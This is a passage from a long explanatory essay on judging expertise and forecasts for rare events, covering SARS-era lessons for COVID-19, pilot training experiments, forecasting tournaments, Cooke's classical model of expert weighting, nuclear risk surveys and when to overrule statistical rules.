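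SARS mostly reached places with close ties to China, and those places had more reason to worry in 2020. Ru and colleagues adjusted for trade with China, population, economic output and continent, and they found a similar pattern outside Asia. The result outside Asia is weaker than it sounds, because Canada was the only country there where SARS killed more than one person. Governments may also have reformed their health agencies after SARS, in which case the faster reaction came partly from laws and laboratories rather than from memory.

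A fast reaction to one pandemic does not prove better judgement. Officials who had been through SARS may have been better at recognising a dangerous virus, or they may have been readier to raise the alarm about any virus. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how the same officials reacted to outbreaks that did not become serious.

Between March and May 2020, places that had previously had SARS deaths had fewer confirmed Covid-19 cases per head, and a smaller share of their patients died. Ru and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because it compares raw averages from a few places with those from many others.

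Some lessons from SARS did not fit COVID-19. In February 2020, Ouyang and Ye warned in *Chinese Economy Took a Hit During SARS, COVID-19 Could Knock It Over* that SARS was too optimistic a guide to the economic damage. China made up only 8.8% of the world economy in 2003, a smaller share than in 2020. People with SARS were mostly infectious once they were visibly ill, so checking for fever and isolating the sick worked well, but people with COVID-19 could infect others before they felt any symptoms. Acting early was a good lesson for both diseases, but screening for fever worked much better for SARS.

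### Pilots who practised without knowing what would fail

Experiments largely avoid selection problems because the researchers decide who gets which experience. In 2018, several of the researchers who had surprised airline pilots with a stall published a test of training for unexpected events. Twenty airline pilots each spent about half an hour in a simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft, flying 14 short runs to practise what to do when an engine or the rudder failed.

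Ten of the pilots knew what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs in blocks. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the order and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the failure. Before each new problem, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong.

Every pilot then flew a circuit from a different airport. One engine lost much of its power during take-off, and later the rudder almost stopped working. The pilots had practised each failure separately but had not practised landing with both.

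| Result of the test flight | Varied, unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine at the critical speed | 19% | 56% |

The last row suggests why. At low speed, the aircraft's controls are too weak to counter the uneven push of one engine at high power, so a pilot who adds power can make the aircraft roll over. Three pilots from the predictable group responded to losing control by adding power. Repeating one failure at a time had apparently taught that group how to respond to each, but not the principle connecting the failures, which the other group learned through varied practice.

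The training did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. The researchers also tested everyone on a fault unrelated to the practice, a speed indicator that read too low. The group with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An instructor watching the practice might have picked the wrong method, because the varied group took longer to identify the failures at that stage. The experiment has important limits. It had only ten pilots in each group, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the benefit shown in the table. The researchers also moved three pilots between groups to balance them. They tested everyone soon after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until a real emergency years later.

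### An hour of training in probability

The pilots learned a principle about aircraft, whereas Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested training that was not tied to any subject in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). The training, given in the tournament that produced the superforecasters, addressed common errors of judgement and taught rules of thumb, such as averaging several estimates when they were available and starting from the base rate in a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases.

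*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers all four years of the tournament. The training took less than an hour, and people who received it had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.200, for example, trained ones would average between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is modest but takes very little training. It recurred over the four years, which shows that the training worked repeatedly, but not that one hour of it would still help four years later.

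The gain is also in dispute. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the tournament data with a statistical model that estimates each person's ability from their forecasts. It allows for other influences on the scores and reaches different conclusions from the original analysis. The general concern about such influences is reasonable, because a forecaster who answers easier questions, or answers them later, will look more accurate without being more skilled.

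Most of the tournament's questions closed within months and concerned familiar kinds of events, for which a reference class is fairly easy to find. Choosing a reference class is the hardest part of judging an unprecedented event, and it was already difficult for the teams that estimated the risk of a catastrophic epidemic.

### How organisations learn from a few failures

An organisation can keep records of events that few of its members have seen. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz described how organisations can learn from very few cases. An organisation can examine a single event in great detail and from several points of view. Investigators of an air crash, for example, can study hundreds of decisions and parts that contributed to it. Organisations can also learn from near misses and imagined events. March and his colleagues cautioned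 that neither method guarantees correct lessons, and that an organisation's members may agree on a wrong interpretation.

Failures may teach organisations more than successes do. Lapré and Nembhard (2010), in a survey of research quoted by Kempf and colleagues, argue that failure makes people question their current practices, while success encourages them to leave things alone. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) tested this on organisations that launch rockets into orbit, where it is usually obvious whether an attempt has failed. They found that organisations improved more from their failures than from their successes, and that what they learned from failure faded more slowly.

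Other processes could produce a similar pattern. The weakest organisations may have left the business, as weak day traders do. A run of failures may also be partly bad luck, which would end even if nobody changed anything. But a failed launch, unlike a successful one, gives engineers a specific fault to find and fix.

An organisation also has to retain what it learns from failures. If 5% of launches fail and an organisation makes ten a year, it will have about 15 failures in 30 years, while an engineer who stays for four years will see about two. That engineer can learn from the other 13 only if colleagues pass on what they learned. When NASA lost Columbia, 17 years after Challenger, its managers had again grown used to damage that the design did not allow for.

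## Can one tell in advance whose judgement to trust?

NASA's engineers judged the Shuttle's risk far better than its managers did, but the clearest evidence of this came from the loss of Shuttles. Someone who needs advice before an event has to choose an adviser by other signs, usually years of service, qualifications, publications and the respect of colleagues.

### Reputation among colleagues

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested these signs at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants worked in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, and their experience ranged from none to 50 years. After brief introductions, they privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their field. Each group then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the answers and answered again.

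People largely agreed about who would do well. In each workshop, colleagues' ratings of a person correlated with that person's years of experience (0.49 to 0.84). They also correlated with the person's self-rating (0.68 to 0.94), even in groups where most people had never met.

The ratings were a weak guide to accuracy. Across the six groups and two rounds of answers, the correlation between ratings and performance ranged from −0.22 to 0.47, and none of the 12 figures was clearly different from zero. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them.

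Their data are also consistent with reputation being a weak guide to accuracy. The groups were so small that a correlation had to exceed about 0.4, or 0.55 in the smallest group, to be statistically significant. The better-regarded people were more accurate in nine of the 12 comparisons, and the average correlation was about 0.18. If that is the true figure, the better regarded of two specialists will be more accurate about 56% of the time. The study also compared accuracy with colleagues' ratings, not years of experience, so it provides only indirect evidence about the value of experience.

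In five of the six workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was about as accurate as its most respected member's, or more accurate. This comparison favours the group, because it uses the respected member's answers from before the discussion, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop.

Other measures of standing have done no better. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a second study in which colleagues' rankings did not match performance well. They also describe a study that gave more weight to experts with more citations, which produced very poorly calibrated forecasts.

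### Whoever called the last crisis

Many people look for someone who foresaw the last disaster. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 economic commentators predict a crash every year, 20 have real insight and foresee half of all crashes, and the rest never predict one. After a crash, 60 people will have predicted it, but only 10 of them have real insight.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that even a perfect forecaster can lose such a contest. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which one-third of the variance was predictable and two-thirds was luck. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast exactly that. Another always forecast the overall average. A third, the "extremist", added 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes to the perfect forecast.

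| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist, who always exaggerates, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme cases. Extreme outcomes usually happen when luck and the predictable factors act in the same direction. Nobody could have forecast the luck, so the perfect forecaster seems to have underestimated the danger, while the extremist's exaggerated forecast happens to be closer to the outcome.

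If the public looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a worthwhile strategy, and skilled forecasters get the blame. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. The estimated chance of a strong shock had been about one in a thousand, and one earthquake does not show that this figure was wrong.

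Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang went further in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), arguing that a correct forecast of an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, and found that the forecasters who had a big success by going against the consensus were the least accurate over the long term. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts, so they are more likely to get one right.

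This result depends on what proportion of the people who make extreme forecasts are reckless. That proportion may well be lower among volcanologists, who rarely issue warnings and are held accountable for false alarms, than among financial commentators.

Forecasters who understand the dilemma can also exploit it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who exaggerates the chance of a disaster gains great credit if it happens and loses nothing if it doesn't, because nobody then checks the forecast.

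A well-designed scoring rule does not fully solve this problem. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider events that could happen at any time, such as a war or an eruption. Organisers usually score these forecasts as soon as the event happens, or at the deadline if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks a war has a 10% chance of starting this year and a 10% chance of starting next year, and values a reward this year 50% more than one next year. Under the Brier score, they do best by forecasting about a 24% chance of war over the two years, although they believe it is 20%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of such exaggeration in data from a forecasting tournament.

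Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by outcome distorts the assessment of forecasters, and that grouping them by forecast avoids this. A better way to judge a famous pessimist is therefore to list all of that person's warnings and count how many came true. For rare events, the list may be too short to settle much.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Another approach is to test the experts. In 1988 the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method for this, now called the *classical model*. As Colson and Cooke describe it, the organisers ask experts the questions that need answering, along with test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.

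For each quantity, an expert gives three figures called *quantiles*. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. They divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The *calibration score* measures how well the answers fit these percentages. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. With *N* test questions, let *s* be the share of true answers that fell in a bin and *p* the share that should have. Then

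*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

and an empty bin adds nothing. *T* is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, *T* roughly follows a known distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability of a *T* at least this large under that distribution. It is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck.

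For example, an expert might answer ten questions, with one true value in the lowest bin, four in each middle bin and one in the highest. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. These contributions add up to 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives a *T* of 0.89, which corresponds to a score of 0.83. The table compares this expert with three others.

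| Truths in the four bins | Likely fault | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | None | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | Ranges perhaps too wide | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 0, 1, 8, 1 | Middle estimates too low | 7.6 | 0.055 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | Ranges much too narrow | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The true value fell outside the last expert's 90% ranges on eight of the ten questions. Ten questions are enough to detect overconfidence this severe, but not to tell the first two experts apart with any certainty.

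An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information score*, which is higher for narrower ones. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's figures and the truth, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this interval that a bin covers, the information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) over the bins, averaged over the questions.

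If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If the cautious expert had a calibration score of 0.83 and the confident one had 0.000005, their weights would be 0.19 and 0.000006. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by factors of thousands, so confidence cannot make up for poor calibration. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

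### What the exam reveals

Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage from invasive species that ships carried into the Great Lakes. Nine specialists estimated how much fishing and other benefits the lakes would have provided if the St Lawrence Seaway, which lets ocean-going ships in, had never opened. Nobody can check these estimates by observation, so the researchers also asked 13 test questions about 2006 figures that US agencies had not yet published.

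All nine specialists had strong credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than 0.00000001. The specialist who gave the narrowest ranges had the worst score, so confidence was again a poor guide to calibration. In the combined forecast, two specialists received 65% and 35% of the weight, and the other seven received none. This forecast scored 0.93 for calibration on the test questions, compared with 0.04 for a simple average of all nine. The two methods gave similar middle estimates, but the simple average's ranges were about a third wider.

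Established experts usually score poorly on calibration, even when the questions are about their own fields. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 such experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

Some of them may have been better than their scores. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that the formula is unfair when the test questions share a common cause. For example, an economist might have forecast 2020 growth for ten countries in the autumn of 2019. The pandemic would have put all ten results in the lowest bin, giving the economist a score below one in a trillion for missing a single event. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

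In three real studies with related questions, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The loss of information is likely to be greatest for the events considered here, since a crisis changes many quantities at once.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

The weighted forecast nearly always beats a simple average on the test questions, but this is weak evidence because the same questions determined the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each of the 33 studies and scored the forecast on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split.

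The weighted forecast had a better combined score than the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would happen about once in 1,000 times. The weighted forecast's combined score was typically 1.4 times that of the simple average on new questions, down from 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

All of this advantage came from narrower ranges. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the simple averages, but their calibration scores were about a quarter lower. A planner who wants to know how bad a flood could get may be better off with the simple average, because a narrower range is more likely to leave out the extremes.

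*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises Cooke's earlier comparisons for judging the forecasts by the same formula that set the weights, which favours the classical model. A separate analysis that Colson and Cooke cite partly answers this criticism. In 74% of its out-of-sample predictions, the weighted forecast's middle estimate was closer to the true value than the simple average's.

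Two earlier sets of tests, which removed one question at a time, found no clear advantage for the weights. Cooke replies that this procedure is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for heads is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens whichever toss is left out, so the combination looks bad every time.

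### When the real question is unlike the test

Colson and Cooke agree that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance on an expert's own subject. The test questions have to resemble the real ones, and those that do can show the value of experience. In an experiment in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, teachers at a technical training institute did significantly better than their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information.

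Almost nothing is known about whether experts who score well on test questions also judge the real questions well. The answers to the real questions were later observed in only two of the first 45 studies and in none of the 33 later ones. Even split-question tests only compare performance on some test questions with performance on others. The Great Lakes specialists did well on test questions about fish catches in 2006, and the researchers then relied on them to estimate what would have happened under different circumstances, which nobody can observe.

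Experts' performance on test questions is probably a better guide to whose judgement to trust when the same kind of question keeps coming up. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that the classical model was a key aid to decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018. An eruption that long provides plenty of relevant test questions. When a technology is new, there are hardly any, so someone has to give a causal argument that the available questions test the skill required.

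### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Choosing an adviser is hardest when no closely related question has been answered. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. The typical specialist or superforecaster spent nine hours on the project's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

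More worried participants pointed to wars involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Less worried participants stressed that deterrence has long worked, that safety mechanisms have improved and that most nuclear states will act rationally.

Part of the disagreement was about the likelihood of events that might set off a catastrophe. The median participant thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. Specialists put the chance of such a conflict at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 1.8%.

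The historical record is compatible with both groups' estimates. No nuclear catastrophe on this scale occurred in the 79 years from 1945 to 2024, which, by the rule of three, is compatible with a risk as high as 3.8% a year. The specialists' estimate amounts to about 0.26% a year and the superforecasters' to 0.05%.

Waiting until 2045 may not help much either. If no catastrophe occurs, that outcome will have been only 1.04 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the specialists'. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, since it is five times as likely on the specialists' estimate.

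One reason to trust nuclear specialists is that, in Tetlock's long-range study, they were better than outsiders at foreseeing which countries would acquire the bomb. They also know about command systems, doctrines and past accidents, which a generalist has to look up. But whether a weapon will be used is a different, though related, question. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues describe, 79 specialists in nuclear proliferation and national security gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. There was none, which counts only slightly against them.

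Superforecasters have avoided exaggeration on many questions, and specialists may be drawn to the subject because they already find it alarming. But most of the superforecasters' record comes from questions that closed within months, and in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, people's short-range accuracy had almost no relation to their views of the long run. Specialists also don't always give higher figures than outsiders. In a 1997 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median specialist put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years at 29%, and the median outsider at 30%.

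Nobody has good grounds for choosing either group outright. Some intermediate forecasts can be checked soon, which may help. For example, the median specialist gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and a 25% chance that Iran would have nuclear weapons by then.

Some decisions don't depend on whose judgement one trusts. The median superforecaster thought that a secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk by 15%. Even if the risk is only 1%, that reduction would save at least 15,000 lives on average. If the specialists are right that the risk is 5% and the network would reduce it by 25%, it would save at least 125,000.

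### When to overrule a statistical rule

Where there are many past cases, a formula may be an alternative to an expert. In the review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical prediction, the clinicians did better in only eight. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, while people's judgements vary, although long practice with good feedback makes them vary less, according to *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*.

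The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* started much of this research, described the classic exception. Suppose a well-founded formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The injury is a definite fact with a large and obvious effect, but the formula doesn't include it, and such injuries are too rare to have shown up in the data behind the formula.

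Few special circumstances are as decisive as a broken leg. If a formula is right 90% of the time, overruling it makes a correct answer more likely only if the special circumstance is more than nine times as common among the formula's failures as among its successes. If the formula is right 99% of the time, the circumstance must be more than 99 times as common. A doctor's feeling that a patient "seems different" will seldom meet this standard. The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, though. An engineer who doubts a formula's prediction that a dam is safe can reasonably order an inspection on much weaker evidence, because missing a fault would be far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

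In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues examined how people use this freedom in business. They collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust the software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

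This pattern fits Meehl's example. People who change a forecast a lot probably have a specific reason, such as a sales promotion missing from the software's data, while those who change it slightly may just be reacting to random movements.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers developed methods that allowed for the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

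The successful judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. A court could have identified them only by recording each override and comparing the results with what the algorithm would have achieved, not by how often they disagreed with the algorithm or how sure they felt.

Organisations can keep such records for bail decisions and sales forecasts, where there are thousands of cases, but not for events that happen once in a generation. For these events, they can still ask anyone who wants to overrule a formula which fact it leaves out and why that fact should have a large effect. For example, a banker could point out that the data behind a loan model contain no year in which the government closed the shops. Citing thirty years in banking would not be enough, since those years may not have included a shutdown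 either.
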